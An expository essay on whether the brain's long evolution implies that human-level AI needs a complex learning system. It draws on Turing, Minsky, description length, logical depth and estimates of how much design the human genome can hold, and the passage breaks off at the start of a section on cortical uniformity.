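# Does the brain's long evolution show that human-level thinking needs a very complex learning system?

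## The argument from evolutionary history and the distinctions it needs

Natural selection has shaped vertebrate nervous systems for about 500 million years (Anthony Zador, *A critique of pure learning*, 2019). The basic plan of the neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain, was in place about 100 million years ago, and modern humans appeared only in the last few hundred thousand years. Neuroscientists and computer scientists disagree about what this history implies for the design of a mind. Some infer that whatever lets a human infant grow into a reasoning adult must be extremely intricate, and that a machine with human abilities would have to reproduce most of that intricacy. Others think the inherited part may be simple, with nearly all the detail of an adult mind coming from experience.

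The dispute is about the learner, which is the system before it has any experience. A learner consists of a learning rule (how experience changes the connections in a brain or network), some initial wiring, and training signals, which are the errors or rewards that determine which changes last. A learned product is what the learner becomes through experience. Adult brains are learned products, and so are the weights of a trained artificial neural network, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Nobody doubts that learned products are very complicated.

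### The premises and their defenders

Step by step, the argument from evolutionary history goes as follows:

1. Natural selection worked on nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years.
2. Selection over so long a time yields intricate design.
3. Human cognition depends on that design.
4. So any learner that reaches human level must be very complex.
5. So machines must reproduce that complexity, including developmental learning: a childhood, with staged growth, a body, caregivers and a long immature period.

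Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defended most of this argument for decades. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, attributed thinking to thousands of specialised subsystems, "the intricate product of hundreds of millions of years of biological evolution." He complained that his colleagues wanted to explain intelligence from as few assumptions as possible, as physicists explain matter, when they should have looked to biology. His practical argument was that formal logic allows no exceptions or approximate matches, while the neural networks of the time lacked the short-term memory needed to parse a sentence. He concluded that a mind that copes with ordinary life would need several kinds of machinery, and managers that switch between them when one gets stuck.

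Minsky's best-known statement of the view is in *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, where he writes that the power of intelligence "stems from our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle." Some of the sources of diversity he lists are plainly inherited, such as brain machinery left over from fish and reptiles and a set of instinctive "protominds". Others are not, including language, culture and the many methods that each person learns. A good part of the diversity Minsky describes is therefore a product of learning, and is little evidence of how complex the learning system has to be.

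Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued more bluntly from long selection to intricate design in a 2011 magazine article. In the passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they said that evolution had precisely shaped every structure in the brain to do a particular thing, and contrasted those structures with a computer's billions of identical transistors.

The argument is strongest when its defenders combine the evolutionary history with facts about living brains. Minsky pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions and nuclei with different architectures, many of them tied to different mental activities. He also invited doubters to try teaching a kitten to read and write. A kitten in a family home gets much of the light, sound and company that a child gets, yet it never learns to read, so something about the human learner must matter. The comparison doesn't show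 how much has to differ, because a kitten also has a far smaller brain, and size alone might account for part of the gap.

Zador reaches the last step by a different argument. He thinks most animal behaviour is innate and that the genome passes it on as rules for wiring a brain. These rules have to be compact because the genome is far too small to specify each connection in a human brain, a limit he calls the genomic bottleneck. He nevertheless concludes that "only a machine structured similarly to a brain" will match human abilities. He argues that what people call general intelligence is a narrow set of human capacities. An aeroplane flies faster than a bird and carries more, but it cannot dive into the water to catch a fish. In his view, a machine built on principles unlike the brain's would fall short of humans in the same way.

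This claim is about resemblance and doesn't support the idea that the learner needs a long description. The analogy is somewhat persuasive if the builder wants a machine that does everything a bird does, but much less so if the goal is to move cargo or prove theorems.

Even if human-level thinking needs intricate inherited structure, it does not follow that an AI needs a childhood. More built-in design could just as well mean less childhood. A colt walks within hours of birth, while humans, who learn the most, have the longest immaturity of any animal. The idea that an AI needs a childhood has a different source. *Learning like a baby* (Guerin, 2011) traces interest in "developmental" AI to the common-sense problem. Nobody could see how to write down everything an average adult knows, so researchers hoped a program might acquire it as infants do. Minsky thought that minds may be almost forced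 to grow in separate stages.

### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing (1950) had set out the opposing view. He wanted a machine that could pass for a human in written conversation, and guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough. The difficulty was writing enough program to fill it. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work was discarded.

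Turing looked for a quicker method in the way adult minds develop. He reasoned that an adult mind results from its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience, so a programmer could write only the initial state and leave the rest to teaching. He compared the child's brain to a notebook from the stationer's, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." He hoped there was so little mechanism that something like it would be easy to program, and he assumed that teaching the machine would take roughly as much work as teaching a child. He presented the notebook comparison as a presumption and offered no evidence about infants.

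Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would build one, teach it, see how well it learned, then change it and try again. He matched this procedure to evolution term by term:

| In evolution | In the experimenter's work |
|---|---|
| Hereditary material | Structure of the child machine |
| Mutation | Changes to the child machine |
| Natural selection | Judgment of the experimenter |

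Turing expected the experimenter to be faster than evolution, for two reasons. First, survival of the fittest measures advantages slowly, because a slightly better design leaves only slightly more descendants over many generations, whereas a teacher can test the pupil directly. Second, mutations are random, whereas an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that would fix it. So Turing could accept that evolution's search had been very long and still deny that anyone had to repeat it.

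He proposed to school the machine like a child but leave out much of the rest of childhood. It would have no legs and perhaps no eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, to show that education can work as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Her case is good evidence that the channel of experience can be narrow, but it doesn't support the idea of the blank notebook, because Keller had inherited a human brain like everyone else.

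Turing left open how simple the child machine should be. He wrote that one might make it as simple as possible or build in a complete system of logical inference. He himself leaned towards the simple end. According to Proudfoot (2017), he wanted to start with an "unorganized machine", one version of which was an early neural network, and have experience organise it into a universal machine, which can carry out any computation.

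Half a century later, Minsky quoted Turing's proposal in *Common Sense*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, and responded that several projects had already tried to build a "baby-machine". All of them made progress at first but then stopped extending their own abilities. Minsky suspected that the programs had failed to invent new ways of representing knowledge, which human brains come equipped to do. He objected only to baby machines that learn from scratch, starting with no useful content, because a human baby "begins equipped with intricate ways to learn."

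The stalled projects are weaker evidence than they look. A learner can stall because its design is too simple or because it has too little data and computation. Minsky himself called his diagnosis a suspicion, and in the same chapter he predicted that very large neural networks would never develop much cleverness, which large language models have since disproved.

In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2015), Michael Nielsen answers the anatomical part of the case with an analogy from astronomy. Stars, planets and comets behave so differently that in the sixteenth century only a foolish optimist would have expected one set of principles to explain them. Newton's law of gravitation then explained them all, and the tides as well. Brain regions with different architectures might likewise arise from shared principles.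 The analogy shows that many different parts need not imply many principles, but it doesn't show that the principles are few. Nielsen allows that intelligence may rest on many distinct mechanisms, each the result of a different selection pressure, and he doubts that anyone will ever express it in a thousand lines of code.

### Four meanings of "complex"

Some of this disagreement is about what "complex" means. Cosma Shalizi's lecture slides *Quantitative Complexity Measures* (2010) quote the physicist Rolf Landauer calling most measures of complexity "conspicuously vacuous". The claim that the brain is complex is also vacuous unless we specify what to count.

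One thing to count is description length. The description length of an object x, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes a standard computer print x and stop:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Here U is the computer and p is a program for it. Switching to a different computer changes K by no more than a fixed constant, because either machine can simulate the other. A string of a million zeros has a very short description, while a string of a million coin tosses almost certainly needs one about as long as the string itself, close to a million bits. Description length is the natural default meaning of "complex" in a dispute about building minds, because someone has to write down the learning system.

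The coin tosses also show that a long description can come from mere accident. Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, observes that genomes carry many "frozen accidents", evolutionary choices that could just as well have gone another way. An engineer would not need to copy those accidents. The length of an evolved design is therefore an upper limit on the length of the shortest design that would do the same job, but the argument from evolution requires a lower limit.

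"Complex" can also just mean large. Zador points out that a single rule, connecting each neuron to its four nearest neighbours, would specify a nervous system with a hundred billion neurons in a grid. "Complex" can also mean that something requires heavy computation. Another of Zador's rules is to take the rules of the board game Go and find the network that plays it as well as possible. That rule fits in a sentence, but carrying it out takes a vast amount of calculation.

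Finally, people call a thing complex when they find it hard to understand, and even a small program can be hard to understand from its outputs. Turing put a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to study the replies and predict the answer to a number they had not yet tried.

The Allen and Greaves argument is mostly about this kind of difficulty. Their "complexity brake" is the tendency of natural systems to require more specialised theory the more closely scientists study them. In AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the software for human-level AI has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from some way of duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. The brake clearly slows anyone waiting for a scientific understanding of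 the brain, but it slows people building from scratch only if they must understand what they build. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside."

Description length also makes the gap between learner and learned product precise. If a learner's final state depends only on its starting design and its experience, then

K(learned product) ≤ K(learner) + K(experience) + a constant.

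A full description of an adult brain may be extremely long even if a description of the learning system it started with is short, because experience can account for the difference. Random noise during the brain's growth also adds to the length. So however complex an adult brain is, that alone can't show that the learning system was complex.

### Search cost and logical depth

The premise that long selection yields intricate design also conflates search effort, meaning the time, trials or computation that go into finding a design, with the length of the design itself. A long search can find a short design. For example, trying every combination of a ten-digit lock may take ten billion attempts, but the correct combination is only ten digits long, or about 33 bits.

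How complex a design evolution can find in a given time depends on how it searches. Blind trial and error over N attempts can be expected to find a design of about log₂N bits. Zador speaks of selection acting on "countless quadrillions" of individuals. A quadrillion blind trials would yield about 50 bits, and a thousand times as many would add only ten. But natural selection keeps partial successes and builds on them, so it can accumulate a far longer design. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution are therefore compatible with either a long design that grew gradually or a short one that was very hard to find.

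The physicist Charles Bennett devised a measure, called logical depth, for objects that are short to describe but slow to produce. An object's logical depth is roughly the number of steps a near-shortest program takes to print it. Bennett's 2012 essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* gives the exact definition, under which an object is d-deep, with s bits of significance, if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps could itself be compressed by at least s bits. Any explanation that produces the object faster than that therefore contains at least s bits of arbitrary assumption.

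Bennett's example is a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that all change colour in step according to one rule. To find a cell's next colour, look at its two nearest neighbours on each side. If exactly two of those four are black, the cell takes the opposite of the colour it had one step ago. Otherwise it takes the same colour that it had one step ago. Starting from a regular pattern with a single flaw in it, the row develops an ever larger and more elaborate structure. A program that prints the millionth row needs only the rule, the starting pattern and the number one million, which takes 20 bits. But unless there is a shortcut, the computer has to work through a million updates to get there. (Proving that no shortcut exists is generally out of reach. Bennett's other candidate is the second million digits of pi, and in 1994 nobody had proved those deep either.)

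Bennett applies the idea to life on earth. Suppose that every chance event in the planet's history had come instead from a short deterministic formula that merely imitates chance. Living things would then have a very short description, but about the same depth as they have now. Age is a poor guide even to depth. An old rock's isotopes record its age, but a computer could quickly simulate its uneventful history. A long and eventful evolutionary history may well have made brains deep, but concluding that the learner has a long description would take separate evidence.

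### Learning rules, priors and training signals

Even if someone measured how much design humans inherit, it would still matter what the design was for. Zador pictures evolution as an outer loop that runs over generations and learning as an inner loop that runs within a single life. Evolution could have supplied learning with several different things.

Evolution could have supplied a learning rule. The textbook example is Hebb's rule, which strengthens the connection between two neurons that are active together: Δw = ηxy, where Δw is the change in the connection's strength, x and y are the activities of the two neurons, and η is a constant that scales the change. The rule is very short and contains nothing specific to faces, food or grammar. No one thinks it is enough for human learning by itself, but it suggests how compact an inherited learning rule might be.

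Evolution could also have supplied priors, or inductive biases, which make a learner favour some conclusions over others before it has seen any data. Zador illustrates these with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A learner that considers only straight lines will predict 10 next. A learner that allows curves with five adjustable numbers can fit the same four points perfectly and predict 42, or any other number. Every learner has some prior. Minsky made the same observation about neural networks, whose architecture always embodies some assumption about which things count as similar, however neutral it seems. Priors vary enormously in the length of their descriptions, from a few words for "prefer straight lines" to what might be several books for a detailed inborn model of other people's minds.

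Evolution also has to build in at least some training signals, such as pain and hunger, because an animal has no experimenter to supply them. Turing's child machine was to have two signals, a punishment that made recent behaviour less likely and a reward that made it more likely. Turing saw that a teacher with no other means of communication can convey no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. Turing therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels for instruction. Minsky worried about the related problem of assigning credit. A machine that learns indiscriminately from everything fills up with irrelevant material, so something has to pick out what is worth keeping.

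A builder may be able to replace each of these in a different way. A different learning rule might work as well as the brain's. More data can sometimes make up for a missing prior. With enough further points on the line, even the flexible learner will stop predicting 42. A human teacher, or a set of correct answers, can provide signals that an animal has to be born with. Evidence is needed to show whether such substitutes can bring a machine to human ability, and what resources that would take.

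Three questions therefore apply to every case, from the human genome to large language models. How much was built into the learner, measured in bits where possible? Was the built-in part a learning rule, a prior or a training signal? Does a machine need it too, or can its builders get the same result with more data, more computation or a different design?

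## How much design the human genome can hold

Almost everything a human inherits biologically arrives in one fertilised egg, and most of the evolved design in that egg is in its DNA. The genome is therefore the natural place to start estimating how much evolution has built into a human learner. DNA is a string of chemical letters called bases. There are four kinds, so recording one base takes two bits. The genome's storage capacity sets one upper limit on the design it can hold. The rate at which natural selection can add information to the genome sets another, and some versions of that argument give far smaller numbers.

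### Storage and wiring

The human genome has about 3 billion bases, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador compares this with a complete list of the brain's connections. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than a thousand connections each, which makes at least 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes log₂10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a list that names the target of every connection needs

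10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if every base did nothing but specify wiring.

The exact ratio depends on the format of the list, but no sensible format would make the list fit in the genome. Neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, and if each neuron's targets were all among the nearest million cells, 20 bits per connection would be enough. The list would still be over 300,000 times too long for the genome. Nielsen, in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, allows ten numbers for each connection and gets 70 quadrillion bits, an even larger mismatch.

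Humans have to inherit rules for growing a brain, but an animal as small as the worm *C. elegans* could in principle inherit its wiring connection by connection. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain. A list of those connections takes about 58,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) puts the smallest genomes of any known DNA-based organism at about 150,000 bases, which is enough to hold the list five times over.

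Zador's calculation rules out a human learning system as intricate as an adult brain. But it doesn't show that the rules are few, because a limit of 750 megabytes leaves room for a great many special mechanisms of the sort Minsky had in mind.

The limit is also not fixed. Zador points out that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one, so evolution could have given humans much more DNA. Even a genome as large as the lungfish's would be about 15,000 times too small to list the human brain's connections. Zador suggests that a small genome might be an advantage, because it favours general wiring rules over narrow ones. But the raw size of a genome is a poor measure of the design it holds, since nobody thinks a lungfish needs 40 times as much design as a person.

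### The share of the genome that matters

Much of the human genome can change without any noticeable effect. To find the parts that matter, geneticists look for purifying selection, in which natural selection tends to remove harmful changes. Peck and Waxman estimate that at least 7% of the genome is under this kind of selection. At two bits per base, that comes to 49 megabytes, as much as the text of about 80 books. Turing's sixty programmers would need about twenty years to write that much. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) puts the share under detectable selection at less than 15%, or at most 112 megabytes.

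Both figures come from counting bases, a method Peck and Waxman regard as unreliable. It overcounts partly because the genetic code is redundant. Three bases can carry up to six bits, but in a protein-coding gene they only specify one of twenty amino acids or a stop signal, which takes only 4.4 bits.

A deeper problem arises when the effect of one base depends on the others. Peck and Waxman illustrate this with a model that Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed in the late 1980s. A population starts with a random genome of L bases and accumulates beneficial mutations until any further single change would be harmful. If each base affects fitness independently, selection changes about three quarters of them and the population reaches the best possible genome. If every base interacts with every other, evolution gets stuck on a minor fitness peak after about ln(3L − 1) changes, which is about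 17 for a bacterium with 5 million bases.

At that point purifying selection protects all 5 million bases, so the counting method would give 10 million bits of design. Yet all but about 17 of those bases are the random ones the bacterium started with. Real genomes fall somewhere between these extremes. The model makes Bennett's point about frozen accidents exact, since an organism can need a base that is still arbitrary as a piece of design.

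Counting can also miss information, because selection on a single base may be too weak to detect. Hledík and colleagues simulated a trait that depended on 1,000 sites, each with two variants. Selection barely changed the odds at any one site, adding about 0.09 bits, but it maintained 88 bits across all the sites. They conclude that regions with no detectable selection could together hold a considerable amount of information. The count could therefore be too high or too low, and "tens of megabytes" is about as precise as the evidence allows for the whole human body.

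The brain's share of the 49 megabytes is largely guesswork. Nielsen writes that no one knows the brain's share of the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees, and assumes a half for the sake of argument. If the brain's share of the whole genome were between a tenth and a half, it would be 5 to 25 of the 49 megabytes. The share isn't well defined either, because many genes that neurons need also function in the heart or the gut. It also includes instructions for the circuits that control breathing, sleep and hormones, which no one would copy into a learning machine.

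### The difference from chimpanzees

Nielsen's own estimate covers only the genetic differences between humans and their nearest relatives. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at roughly 125 million bases, about 4% of the genome. At two bits each, that makes 250 million bits. Allotting half of this to the brain gives 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes. English text carries about one bit per letter, so Nielsen compares this to 25 million words, some thirty times the length of the King James Bible. He thinks no single person could understand that much, but that a group of specialists might.

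Nielsen guesses that these 125 million bits contain the most interesting principles of human thought. He gives no evidence for this beyond sympathy with what he calls conventional human chauvinism, and he allows that the principles might instead lie in what humans and chimpanzees share, in which case a human brain would be a minor upgrade of a chimpanzee's. If most of what makes learning possible is common to all apes, his number leaves most of it out, because it covers only the difference between the two species.

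The figure of 125 million bits probably overstates the difference. About half of the changes presumably happened on the chimpanzee side of the family tree, and most of the rest probably have no effect. If 7% to 15% of the human-side changes matter, as in the genome at large, and half of those concern the brain, then 2 to 5 million bases remain, or roughly one megabyte at two bits each. But two bits give only the new letter, not its position. For a few million changes scattered over 3 billion places, each position takes another eleven or twelve bits, which raises the total to between 4 and 7 megabytes.

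The complete ape genomes that geneticists published in 2025 include repetitive stretches that earlier comparisons had to leave out. Duplicated and rearranged DNA can greatly increase the number of bases that differ between humans and other apes, but it adds much less to the information needed to describe the difference. Nielsen's method counts a duplicated stretch of a million bases as two million bits, even though about 100 bits can specify where the original starts, how long it is and where the copy goes. A higher count of differing bases would therefore not mean that humans have correspondingly more design of their own.

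### How fast selection can add information

The argument from rate goes back to the population geneticist Motoo Kimura. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured the information in a genetic constitution by how improbable it would be by chance. Selection makes the improbable common, but at a cost. For a better version of a gene to replace the old one, carriers of the old one must leave fewer descendants, and the average fitness of the population suffers in the meantime. Geneticists call this loss the substitutional load, L. In Kimura (1960), *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, the rate at which information accumulates is

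H = L / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 L bits per generation.

Kimura estimated L at 0.199 by assuming one gene substitution every 300 generations and adding a hypothesis about how mutation rates evolve, which he checked against fruit fly data. This value gives 0.29 bits per generation. At that rate, animals would have gained about 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began. That total covers every improvement in the organisation of higher animals, including their brains.

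According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), Kimura's link between cost and information applies very generally to asexual populations but fails with recombination, the reshuffling of two parents' genes in their offspring. This limitation matters for humans, who reproduce sexually.

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, the physicist Robert Worden (2022) argues that a similar limit still applies when organisms reproduce sexually, defending a result he first published in 1995. He counts information in observable traits. A species whose members all have blue eyes has one more bit than a species split evenly between blue and brown. When a mating pair has N offspring on average, Worden's limit for the long-term gain is about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. For four offspring that is one bit, which has to cover the immune system, the limbs and everything else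 as well as the brain.

Worden assumes, for illustration, that the brain's design can gain a tenth of a bit of information per generation. He estimates that 100 million generations have passed since complex animals appeared, which gives an approximate upper limit of 10 million bits, a little over a megabyte, for the design of any animal brain. Because the human brain has grown quickly for only about 2 million years, he concludes that at most a few percent of its design arose in that time, and that language must mostly reuse abilities that other primates already had.

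David MacKay, also a physicist, got a very different answer in 1999, as Worden recounts. In MacKay's model, a genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. Each generation, the population doubles and the fitter half survives. Among random genomes, the number of good bits has a standard deviation of √G/2, so removing the lower half raises the average by about 0.4√G. Recombination then restores the spread, so the next generation can gain about as much again. For a genome of 10⁸ bits, the gain is about 4,000 bits per generation. Without recombination, the whole population gains only about one bit per generation.

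Worden calls MacKay's assumption that good bits simply add up absurd. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell works only if every enzyme in it works, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum, and one zero makes the whole product zero. Multiplication alone is not a problem for MacKay's model, because ranking individuals by a product is the same as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. The zeros are a problem when evolution has to assemble a new organ from parts that are useless separately. They matter less for variation that already exists in a population, where the typical variant has a small effect. Hledík and colleagues note that genome-wide studies often find traits that depend on many such variants.

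Worden tries to show the absurdity with an example. Suppose an innovation needs 40 bits of new design and raises fitness by 20%. It is too improbable to appear all at once, so it evolves in ten steps of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. One individual in sixteen has a given step by chance, and the step takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. Ten steps therefore take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

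The calculation is correct for steps that must happen one after another. But recombination allows improvements in different genes to spread at the same time and come together in the same descendants. If all ten steps could spread at once, the 40 bits would take about 130 generations, and hundreds of other traits might be improving meanwhile. Worden concedes that neither his example nor his original mathematics is rigorous.

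### The general bound

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik proved a limit that covers both sexual and asexual populations. They define information by comparing two versions of evolution, one with selection and one without. Let ψ(u) be the probability of an outcome u when selection operates, and φ(u) its probability when only chance and mutation do. The information is then

D = Σ ψ(u) log₂[ψ(u)/φ(u)].

If selection fixes n bases exactly and leaves the rest to chance, D is 2n bits. The definition also works when selection only shifts the odds.

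In each generation the gain can be no larger than

ΔD ≤ k N ⟨C⟩.

N is the size of the population. k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on the choice of both parents. C measures how unequal reproduction is:

C = Σ x w log₂ w,

where x is the share of the population with a given genotype and w is that genotype's fitness relative to the average. The angle brackets mean the expected value. If everyone has the same prospects, w is 1 throughout and C is zero. If half the population has twice the average number of offspring and the other half has none, C is one bit.

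Kimura and Worden allowed roughly that one bit per generation for the whole population. The new bound is N times higher, or 2N times with two selected parents, because selection can bias the choice of each parent for every member of the new generation. In a population of 10,000, these biases can add up to a lot of information.

Bits of selection add up fully only when selection is weak. Suppose a new mutation appears in one member of an asexual population of 10,000. By chance, it has a 1 in 10,000 probability of eventually taking over. A breeder could make this certain by letting only that individual reproduce, a gain of log₂10,000 ≈ 13 bits. But the breeder has then chosen the parent of all 10,000 offspring, at 13 bits each, and so has used about 130,000 bits of selection to gain 13. The rest only made the mutation take over in one generation, which has no effect on the final result. Under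 weak selection, chance causes most of the change in the population and selection only shifts the odds of where it ends up, so hardly any of the selection is wasted.

According to Hledík and colleagues, the older limits were so strict because they came from models without chance, in which selection alone has to spread every favored gene variant through the whole population. But a single weakly selected site gains very little information, so information accumulates quickly only if selection acts on a very large number of sites at once.

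Actual evolution may stay far below the bound. As an illustration, the three authors calculate that a population of 10,000 could add information amounting to a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations, using a modest amount of variation in fitness. But they consider this unlikely to have happened. Some selection is strong and therefore inefficient, and selection that changes direction undoes its earlier effects. Selection also has to keep removing new harmful mutations, which uses up variation in fitness without adding information.

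### The 25-megabyte ceiling

In the 2007 essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, tried to use that last task, protecting what the genome already holds, to set a limit on the entire human design. He started from a principle that geneticists summarise as "one mutation, one death". Harmful mutations have to disappear as fast as copying errors create them, and each disappearance takes a death or a failure to reproduce. A mild mutation takes as many deaths to remove as a severe one. If it kills one carrier in 10,000, it will spread to about 10,000 carriers before it causes a death.

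Yudkowsky estimated selection in mammals at about one bit per generation and copying errors at one per 10⁸ bases. From these figures, it seemed that selection could protect at most 10⁸ bases. At two bits per base, that is 25 megabytes, which would hold everything meaningful in the human genome. He told a commenter that this included the brain's core learning algorithms.

Yudkowsky then wrote a short program to check his reasoning. Each pair of simulated parents had four children, recombination was random, and the fitter half of the population survived. The program did not reproduce the limit. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote it in a faster language and reported that the amount of information selection could support rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate, not with the inverse, as Yudkowsky had argued.

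The explanation, according to LessWrong's summary, is that one death can remove many mutations. If individuals carry an average of M harmful mutations, the number varies between individuals by about √M. When the half of the population with more mutations dies, the average therefore drops by about √M. A genome of G bases with an error rate of μ per base acquires μG new mutations per generation, and selection can remove them as fast as they arise if μG is no larger than about √G. G can therefore be as large as about 1/μ². For an error rate of 10⁻⁸, this is 10¹⁶ bases, millions of times more than humans have.

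The simulation assumes random mating and perfect elimination of the less fit half, so the limit in nature must be lower, but a few million times is a large margin. Yudkowsky added a warning to his essay and advised readers not to cite his calculation. He still believed in some limit of this kind, partly because nobody observes species gaining thousands of bits per generation, and partly because dogs do not seem more complex than dinosaurs. His derivation failed, but that doesn't show that the human genome holds more than 25 megabytes of information. However, the 7% that Peck and Waxman cite is about 210 million bases, twice as many as he thought selection could protect.

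### Six million years of human evolution

How much design could be specifically human depends heavily on which rate is right. If the human and chimpanzee lines separated 6 million years ago and a generation lasts 25 years, there have been 240,000 generations since. For a population of 10,000 with two selected parents and a variance V of 0.1 in relative fitness, C is about V/(2 ln 2) when selection is weak, which gives 0.072 bits. The general bound is then 2 × 10,000 × 0.072, or about 1,440 bits per generation.

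| Rate | Bits per generation | Total over 240,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Worden's illustrative share for the brain | 0.1 | 3 kilobytes |
| Kimura's estimate, whole body | 0.29 | 9 kilobytes |
| One bit per generation, whole body | 1 | 30 kilobytes |
| Bound of Hledík and colleagues, whole body | about 1,440 | about 43 megabytes |

By Nielsen's conversion, 30 kilobytes equals only about 48,000 words of English, the length of a short novel. That would have to cover everything selection has added to the human body and brain since the split. If 30 kilobytes were the true limit, it would be strong evidence that human intelligence came mostly from enlarging an ape's brain.

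The 43 megabytes, by contrast, are more than the whole raw difference between the two genomes, which is about 31 megabytes by Nielsen's count. The general bound therefore allows selection to have chosen every one of the 125 million bases that differ, though no one believes it did. Over longer periods the bound is even looser. At 1,440 bits per generation, 100 million generations would yield 18 gigabytes, more than twenty times what the human genome can store.

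The limit on the design is therefore the genome's capacity, counting only the part that affects fitness. That gives tens of megabytes for a human body and perhaps 5 to 25 megabytes for the brain. The one-bit limit would be far tighter, but the case for it in a sexual species depends on mathematics that its author does not call rigorous, and the proven bound is too loose to matter.

Even if the one-bit limit were correct, it would apply only to the information that selection has chosen. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this point in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He imagined a program in which many bits arise at random and the programmer may fix at most K of them. Far more than K bits of the finished program could be useful, because the chosen bits would have come to depend on the random ones. A genome might likewise contain only a megabyte of selected information and still need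 many megabytes to describe. An engineer might have great trouble telling the selected information from the accidental.

This upper limit only partly settles the argument from evolution. The learner's description is many millions of times shorter than the adult brain's, but 5 to 25 megabytes would still be a very long program for the notebook-like child brain that Turing imagined. The brain's rules for learning could fill that space or take up a tiny part of it, and we cannot tell which from the size of the genome.

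### The cell that reads the genome

All of these calculations treat DNA as a complete description, but a genome produces nothing without a living cell to read it and months of growth in which each stage sets the conditions for the next. Peter Robin Hiesinger's book *The Self-Assembling Brain* is about this growth, and Kevin Mitchell and Nick Cheney have described the genome as a generative model, a compact code that yields an organism only through the machinery that decodes it. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised this objection by asking whether anyone had measured the complexity of the "interpreter" that reads the DNA, which might be greater than that of any genome.

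The objection is sound in principle. Peck and Waxman caution that the constant separating description lengths on different machines can matter a great deal unless the amount of information is large. A cell is a very unusual machine, so the constant for translating from cells to ordinary computers might be big.

The cell's role as interpreter probably doesn't overturn the estimate, though. The interpreter consists mostly of proteins and structures that proteins build, and the genome already contains the instructions for those proteins, so counting them as part of the cell would count the same information twice. Interpretation also depends heavily on the laws of chemistry, but those have a short description. The remaining information is whatever the egg passes on independently of DNA, such as the arrangement of its membranes and chemical marks that affect which genes are active. That is hard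 to quantify. But natural selection can build up design only in something that varies and is copied reliably over thousands of generations, and DNA meets that condition far better than anything else in the egg.

Comparisons between species are even safer. Human and chimpanzee cells read DNA in practically the same way, so the machinery that reads it contributes about equally to both species and can explain little of the difference in their intelligence.

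Growth is a different matter from the cell's machinery. Kimura wrote that genetic information becomes information about the body as the organism develops. A long process of growth can turn a short set of rules into an elaborate brain, but apart from chance events and outside influences, it adds nothing to the length of the shortest description. It does add logical depth, in Bennett's sense. This counts against Nielsen's hope that a group of specialists could one day work out the principles of human thought from the genetic differences, because they might know every letter of the DNA and still be unable to predict the brain.

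A short stretch of DNA can make a growing nerve fibre turn towards a particular chemical only because the cell supplies the fibre, the means of moving it and the sensors on its tip. Someone who wanted to run the genome's instructions on a computer would have to program all of that first, and the simulation would take an enormous amount of computation. But an engineer who only wants the resulting connections doesn't need nerve fibres or chemicals, and can often specify a regular pattern of wiring in a line or two of code. The genome's instructions may therefore be much longer than the shortest program for an equivalent learner. Worden makes a related point when he calls the genetic encoding of form and behaviour very inefficient.

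## The cerebral cortex: one repeated circuit or many special parts

Five to 25 megabytes could hold either one learning circuit that the brain copies everywhere or hundreds of unrelated circuits with separate evolutionary histories. The cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, is the obvious place to look for an answer because people depend on it for seeing, speaking and planning.

Most of the human cortex has six layers of cells. Signals from the senses arrive mainly in the fourth layer, through a relay station called the thalamus. The layers above it send signals mostly to other parts of the cortex, and the layers below it send them to the rest of the brain and the spinal cord. Cells that lie directly above one another connect densely, so the cortex resembles a sheet of many narrow columns. In his essay *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, estimates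 that the cortex has about 100 million of these repeating units.

### One procedure or many modules

The neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle discovered the columns in the 1950s by lowering electrodes into the cortex of cats. Cells directly below one another responded to the same kind of stimulation in the same part of the body, but the response could change abruptly a short distance to the side. In 1978 Mountcastle proposed that every part of the neocortex carries out the same basic procedure, an idea neuroscientists call cortical uniformity. On this view, the visual cortex deals with sight only because its input comes from the eyes.

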